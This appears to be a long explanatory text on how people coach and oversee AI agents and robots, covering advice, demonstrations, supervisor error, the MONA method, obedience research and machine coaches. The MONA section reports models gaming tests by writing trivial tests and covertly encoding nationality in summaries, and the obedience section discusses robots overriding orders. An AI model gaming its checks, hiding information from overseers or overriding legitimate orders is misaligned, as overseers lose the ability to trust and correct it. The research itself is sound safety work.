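In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), 24 people aged 18 to 62 each trained two agents by voice to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. One agent learned from comments such as "that's great" or "that is a bad idea". The other followed the directions "up", "down", "left" and "right".

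The agent that took advice kept going in the named direction for a set number of steps, as if someone had given it a push, and then went back to choosing its own actions. It also remembered the advice for each location it passed through, until the person replaced it. In one simulation, "down" followed by "right" was enough for a ten-step route, because each word lasted for five steps. To choose how long advice should last, Krening and Feigh use

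$$S = \Delta t \times U$$

Here S is the number of steps each piece of advice covers, Δt is the time the person should have between instructions, and U is the number of steps the agent takes per second. The suggested starting value for Δt is two to eight seconds. If the agent takes two steps a second, advice that lasts four seconds covers eight steps.

People took less time to train the agent that followed advice (p = 0.0008), and it earned more reward (p = 3 × 10⁻⁷). They also found it less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input. The number of inputs did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.26), and Krening and Feigh conclude that both took the same effort. That conclusion is too strong, because a moderate difference could go undetected with only 24 people, but the result suggests that a spoken instruction is not much harder to give than a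 spoken judgement.

Some of the benefit may have come from how the agents responded. The agent that took advice followed it immediately and retained it, while the other changed its behaviour less visibly. According to Krening and Feigh, people's frustration depended mainly on whether they felt powerless, whether the agent's choices were clear, how complex the instructions had to be, and whether the agent acted on them immediately. In earlier work, Krening and Feigh had found that people became more frustrated when an agent followed advice only some of the time.

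Neither study fully tests coaching. Programmers had fixed the meaning of "left" and "right", so nobody had to teach the agents what the advice meant. Krening and Feigh's agent also stored each instruction as the action to take in that location, which makes it closer to an agent that learns from corrections. The studies do show that people can give next-step instructions at least as easily and accurately as live scores, provided they know what the agent should do.

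### The coach's skill

Knowing the next step may not be enough if the robot responds badly to the way the coach describes it. In an early air fryer experiment, π0.7's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after half an hour of rewording. Lucy Shi gave these figures to TechCrunch in April 2026, in an article that BusinessGhana republished. The company's announcement, by Ai and colleagues, doesn't include them, and the article doesn't say how many attempts they are based on. A success rate of exactly 5% requires at least 20 attempts, so the tests may have taken longer than the rewording.

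As the example shows, advice units don't measure the work of developing the instructions. The final wording may contain the same number of instructions as the first, so both would count as the same number of units even though the final one took half an hour to develop. Like grounding, this is initial work that later attempts can also benefit from. Half an hour is a lot if a coach needs the instructions only once, but negligible if thousands of robots can use them.

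The coach also has to break the task into steps, such as opening the toaster and pressing the right button. Most people could give those instructions, though they might not guess which step will be hard for the robot.

Demonstrating requires its own skills, which can take much longer to acquire. The people who recorded π0.7's demonstrations of folding laundry had an average of 375 hours of experience operating robots remotely, though the company doesn't report how much a demonstrator needs. When these operators first tried the same task with a pair of heavier industrial arms, they succeeded only about as often as π0.7, which had never trained on laundry data from those arms, so their skill evidently depended partly on the robot they were used to.

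### Demonstrations are getting cheaper

Coaching also has to compete with easier ways of demonstrating. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* that the robot maker Figure decided in 2026 to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores such as folding laundry. Even cheap demonstrations like these can be very expensive in bulk. People already know how to fold their own clothes, so nobody has to learn a robot's controls. However, an ordinary video doesn't record the actions a robot would need to take, so developers have to find another way for the robot to learn from it.

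Other developers are reducing the number of demonstrations needed for each task. Li (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that Generalist's robot model GEN-1.5 can attempt a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The person performs the task with a pair of simple grippers, and the robot then tries it with the objects in new positions, without further training. Generalist describes the demonstration as reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do. Such a short demonstration can't teach a robot how to grasp things.

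Like coaching, this approach takes a lot of work at the start, in this case by the model's developers, and then very little human effort for each new task. Generalist's previous model, GEN-1, had already used more than 500,000 hours of data. In the break-even formula, a ten-second demonstration makes d so small that coaching can save little human effort. Coaching would then be worthwhile mainly when a person can't perform the task even with simple grippers, or when a long task has too many steps for one short demonstration.

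### What each scheme asks of the person

In practice, the schemes differ mainly in the skill a person needs, when they have to help, how closely they have to pay attention, and what equipment they use. Knox and colleagues point out that the same scoring buttons can work for every task, whereas demonstration controls have to suit the particular agent.

| Scheme | Skill | Timing | Attention | Equipment |
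|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performing the task in a form the agent can learn from | Usually before the agent acts | Full attention while recording | Controls that record actions, or grippers or a camera for some newer models |
| Takeover | Operating the agent and spotting trouble early | During the attempt | Constant, unless the agent can signal for help | Controls that can switch between the person and the agent |
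| Live score | Judging recent actions quickly | Just after each action | Constant while scoring | Buttons or a microphone |
| Comparison or end-of-task mark | Recognising the better attempt or a success | Any time after the attempt | Short periods of viewing | A recording, or a view of the result |
| Live advice | Knowing the next step and expressing it in a way the agent understands | Before the agent chooses its next action | Watching throughout, with occasional input | A microphone or screen, and an agent that can follow advice |
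| Advice on recordings | The same as for live advice | After each round of unaided attempts | Separate sessions, repeated as the agent changes | Recordings, and an agent that can follow advice |

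## What happens when the supervisor is wrong or knows less than the agent

In 2016, in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players took for a blunder. They understood how good it was only after the game. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *MONA* (2025) that no human overseer could have predicted how much the move would help.

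Suppose human experts are training a Go program that has just found a good move none of them would play. The move never appears in their demonstrations, so behavioural cloning gives it a probability close to zero. An expert who scores each move gives it a low score. A coach advises a different move, and if the program follows the advice, nobody learns what the surprising move would have achieved. The program can be rewarded for the move only through the result of the game, and the person who records that result has to know the rules but doesn't have to play well.

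A demonstrator has to know how to act, a scorer has to recognise good behaviour, and a coach has to know the next step. The more the person decides, the more their knowledge limits the agent. A coach who names every move decides everything, whereas one who gives waypoints to a four-legged robot limits only its route, so the robot can learn to walk in ways the coach could not have described. Marking each of a Go program's moves as good or bad limits it to the marker's understanding of the game, but marking only wins and losses does not. An agent trained on demonstrations can improve on them if it then practises and learns from the results, as Recap's robots did.

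People can safely judge a Go-playing agent by its results because winning is exactly what the players want. In other tasks, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, a strategy that nobody understands may be better than anything people have found, or it may exploit a mistake in the reward, and people can't always tell which.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Recognising a good result is often easier than producing one. A person can check a proposed route through the maze by following its 20 moves, while an agent choosing moves at random needs about a trillion attempts to find it. But following the route confirms only that it reaches the goal. To confirm that no shorter route exists, the person has to search the maze themselves.

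Mathematical proofs are the clearest case for evaluative feedback. Proof-checking programs such as Lean test whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. They can reliably accept or reject a proof that no mathematician could have found, so an agent can train on the results even when nobody could have coached it through the proof. People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended.

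*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if experts agree on what counts as success and can verify it. Fuzzy tasks lack such clear criteria. Some are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus, but people make systematic errors on others. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Later experiments and a new theory corrected this belief.

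Bowkis and colleagues mainly consider the use of AI agents to research whether a more capable agent is safe to release, a task where correction may come too late. Researchers can't safely give the new agent a chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge what the results show. Combining the results is also difficult. Two tests that each miss a dangerous fault 10% of the time will both miss it 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if a shared flaw makes them always fail together. So even when a long task is divided into pieces that people can judge, someone still has to judge how the pieces fit together.

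Training on people's approval can make this worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If training eliminates the mistakes they caught, the agent's next piece of work contains 5 obvious mistakes and 45 subtle ones. That is half as many mistakes, but reviewers catch only 9 of them and miss 41, compared with 50 missed before.

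It is also hard to help people judge an AI system they know is usually but not always right, according to two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Machine judges have difficulties too. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), AI agents that rated code for converting neuroscience data missed many real mistakes and objected to many acceptable choices. Their ratings became useful only once they had a reference solution, which meant that someone had already done the task.

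Coaching doesn't solve this problem, because people who can't recognise a good result are even less likely to know the next step towards one.

### Keeping the agent within what people understand

A supervisor's limits can also protect people from strategies they can't check. Farquhar and colleagues use them this way in a method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns to choose

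$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\; \bigl[r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)\bigr]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. As in TAMER, rewards from later steps don't count, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a later trick that the overseer doesn't foresee.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI grader checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. This model earned more reward than one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning let the reward for the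 code influence how the model wrote the tests, while MONA did not.

Approval has to reflect what the overseer expects, not what later happens. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans using only the summaries. Nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey it through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this, but the behaviour returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen model made from the summaries.

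MONA can work even when the overseer's foresight is quite poor. In a small grid world, an agent trained with very noisy approval could still do the task properly if training also let it look some steps ahead. However, an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn AlphaGo's Move 37, and the method doesn't prevent the agent from fooling the overseer with one action, such as a flattering answer. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future agents whose strategies people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

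### Wrong advice

In most of the simulated experiments by Watkins and colleagues, the coach never made a mistake. To test the effect of wrong advice, they replaced a share of the offset waypoints in Point Maze with points in neighbouring cells while the agent was learning new mazes. They kept giving each wrong waypoint for as long as it takes to reach the next one. Heavy noise significantly reduced the agent's performance.

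Even occasional errors affect many attempts. If 20% of waypoints are wrong and a route has five, the advice is entirely correct in only about a third of attempts. A waypoint that is off by one cell may also be on the other side of a wall, so a small error in position can cause a long detour.

Watkins and colleagues suggest that their test may be unrealistically harsh, because a real teacher would probably notice the agent failing to reach a waypoint and correct the mistake. But the test is lenient in one respect, because its errors are random, whereas a coach who doesn't know about a shortcut gives the same poor advice every time. The agent reaches every waypoint, so nothing alerts the coach, and further coaching makes the agent more likely to take the longer route.

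Occasional wrong scores do less damage if the trainer judges the same action repeatedly. The Advise algorithm, for example, lets later correct scores outweigh an earlier wrong one. A wrong waypoint, however, immediately sends the agent to the wrong place. In the CoachSI experiments, robots did worse with the wrong next step than with their original instruction. Discarding failed rollouts removes some of the damage but keeps rollouts that succeed slowly. A reward for the task itself could favour the faster route, which is one reason to follow coaching with ordinary reinforcement learning.

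### Following the coach or doing the task

Rewarding an agent for following advice during grounding makes sense, because a coach can't direct it to anything new if it follows only advice that matches what it would have done anyway. But an agent that has learned to obey perfectly will follow a wrong waypoint into a dead end, even if it could have found the goal without advice.

Obedience can also be dangerous. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that can refuse orders, includes a scenario in which a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift it anyway, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly. The benchmark's lower bound is a policy that obeys every command.

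Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, work out what a robot gives up by always obeying. In their model, the person knows what they want and the robot does not, but the person sometimes gives the wrong order. The probability that they order action a in state s is

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(Q(s,a)/\beta\bigr)$$

Q measures how good the action is for the person, and β measures how erratic their orders are. If one of two possible actions has a Q that is higher by 2, a person with a β of 1 orders the better one 88% of the time, and a person with a β of 2 orders it 73% of the time.

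The robot can treat these orders as evidence of what the person wants. If a passenger has asked for the quiet route 20 times and then asks for the noisy one, the last order may have been a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which makes the best use of all the orders so far does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and eventually does better if the person makes mistakes. Its advantage is largest with the most erratic people, although it takes longer to learn what they want. The proof covers a series of independent choices and assumes that the robot has a correct model of how people make mistakes and what they might care about.

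A robot's model of what a person wants will often be wrong, which is the argument for deferring to the person. Suppose a passenger asks a car to slow down because a child is asleep in the back, but the car's model includes only journey time and safety. The car may treat the order as a mistake and keep its speed. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. A robot whose model includes irrelevant factors is more obedient, and still does better than one that obeys blindly. They therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience and including too much in the model rather than too little. They also show that a robot using one simple method of estimating preferences should obey almost any first order. If it often doesn't, its model is probably missing something and it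 should defer to the person.

Another reason to want an agent to defer is that people can correct it only if it responds to them. An agent with a faulty model may be most confident when it most needs correcting. Obeying a bad waypoint usually wastes a few moves, but ignoring an order to stop can do far more harm. It is reasonable to let an agent question a route but require it to stop when told, provided the order comes from someone entitled to give it. Milli and colleagues give the example of a car, which should not let a child accidentally switch on manual driving.

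Advice distillation makes this harder because the unaided policy has no input for advice. People still need another way to stop or redirect an agent that has learned to work without a coach.

### Machine coaches

Competent human coaches are scarce, and for some tasks there are none. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to take their place. Another model, the actor, attempts a problem. The coach reads the attempt and writes notes on what went wrong and what to try next, and the actor tries again with the notes. The coach is trained by reinforcement learning and receives a reward if a program finds the second answer correct. The actor's parameters never change. In the main experiments, the two models start identical, so the coach begins with no knowledge that the actor lacks.

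The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns are for the second attempt:

| Task | Actor's size (parameters) | Actor alone | Actor revising its own attempt | With untrained coach | With trained coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 1.7 billion | 7.4 | 36.5 | 23.4 | 65.4 |
| Sokoban (pushing a box to a target) | 4 billion | 3.8 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 23.6 |
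| Mathematics | 1.7 billion | 61.4 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics | 4 billion | 67.7 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 8 billion | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.9 |

Nine rounds of notes from coaches trained for repeated use raised the results further, to 73.0% on FrozenLake and, for the largest model, 85.6% in mathematics.

On FrozenLake, the actor retries the same map, so the notes can contain the answer. One published example lists the positions of the holes and the winning moves. The researchers also trained coaches to write notes that would help with other problems. This worked well in the games, where every map has the same hidden rules, but not in mathematics. The smallest actor solved 64.4% of new mathematics problems without notes and 51.3% with notes from a different problem. The largest improved slightly, from 77.2% to 78.4%. Even in the games, general advice can be unsafe.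 The published example of such advice for FrozenLake recommends a route through a cell that is a hole on the map in the first example.

A machine coach doesn't have to be more capable than the agent. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they paired the 4-billion-parameter actor with coaches of all three sizes, whereas a stronger actor made a large difference. The coach can be weak because it learns from the answer checker during training which advice works.

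In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) tested a coach without this kind of training. The agent explored software projects to explain how they worked or identify risks in the code. After each turn, a panel of AI judges assessed its progress, and the coach then let it continue, gave it a hint, or rejected its attempt to finish. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, and the judges and coach ran on DeepSeek-V3.

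In 24 coached runs, the agent took 2.5 times as many turns as without a coach and opened 3.4 times as many files, but the code it had read supported its conclusions less well. Other AI models scored this support from 0 to 1, and the scores fell from around 0.85–0.95 to a median of about 0.68. Late in the longer runs, the coach repeatedly rejected the agent's conclusions. Run length may explain part of the decline, since the agent can lose earlier material when its context fills up. Still, the rejections suggest that the coach could find fault with a conclusion but could not tell the agent how to reach a better one.

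Training a coach on the results of its advice requires a standard for judging those results. Chen and colleagues use the answer checker. Open-ended requests, such as writing a chapter of a travel guide, have no correct answer to check against, so another model has to provide the standard. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using the same model for this. As a judge, the model scores each answer from 1 to 10. As a coach, it writes general lessons based on the answer, and the agent learns to respond without those lessons as it would with them in its prompt.

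An 8-billion-parameter model won 34.5% of comparisons with a reference model before training. Training with a copy of itself as judge raised this to 37.3%, and with the copy as coach to 40.0%. When GPT-4o filled these roles instead, judging gave a slightly better result on this benchmark (38.2% against 37.4%), but coaching gave better results on the other four.

However, GPT-4o also wrote the criteria used in training and graded the final answers on every benchmark. Ye and colleagues report that a stronger evaluator found the same trends, which makes the improvement more credible. But detailed advice can pass on a coach's mistaken preferences as effectively as its good ones, and the agent was still learning to meet GPT-4o's criteria, even when a copy of the agent did the coaching.

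Tayal and colleagues report that an agent that coaches itself corrects its errors less well when its critic has the same blind spots, and that criticising itself can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Debate between several models doesn't solve this if they share biases. An outside check, such as running the agent's code, can reveal errors that all the models miss. But many tasks have no such check, and even when the agent learns that its code has failed, it may misread the cause and fix the wrong thing.
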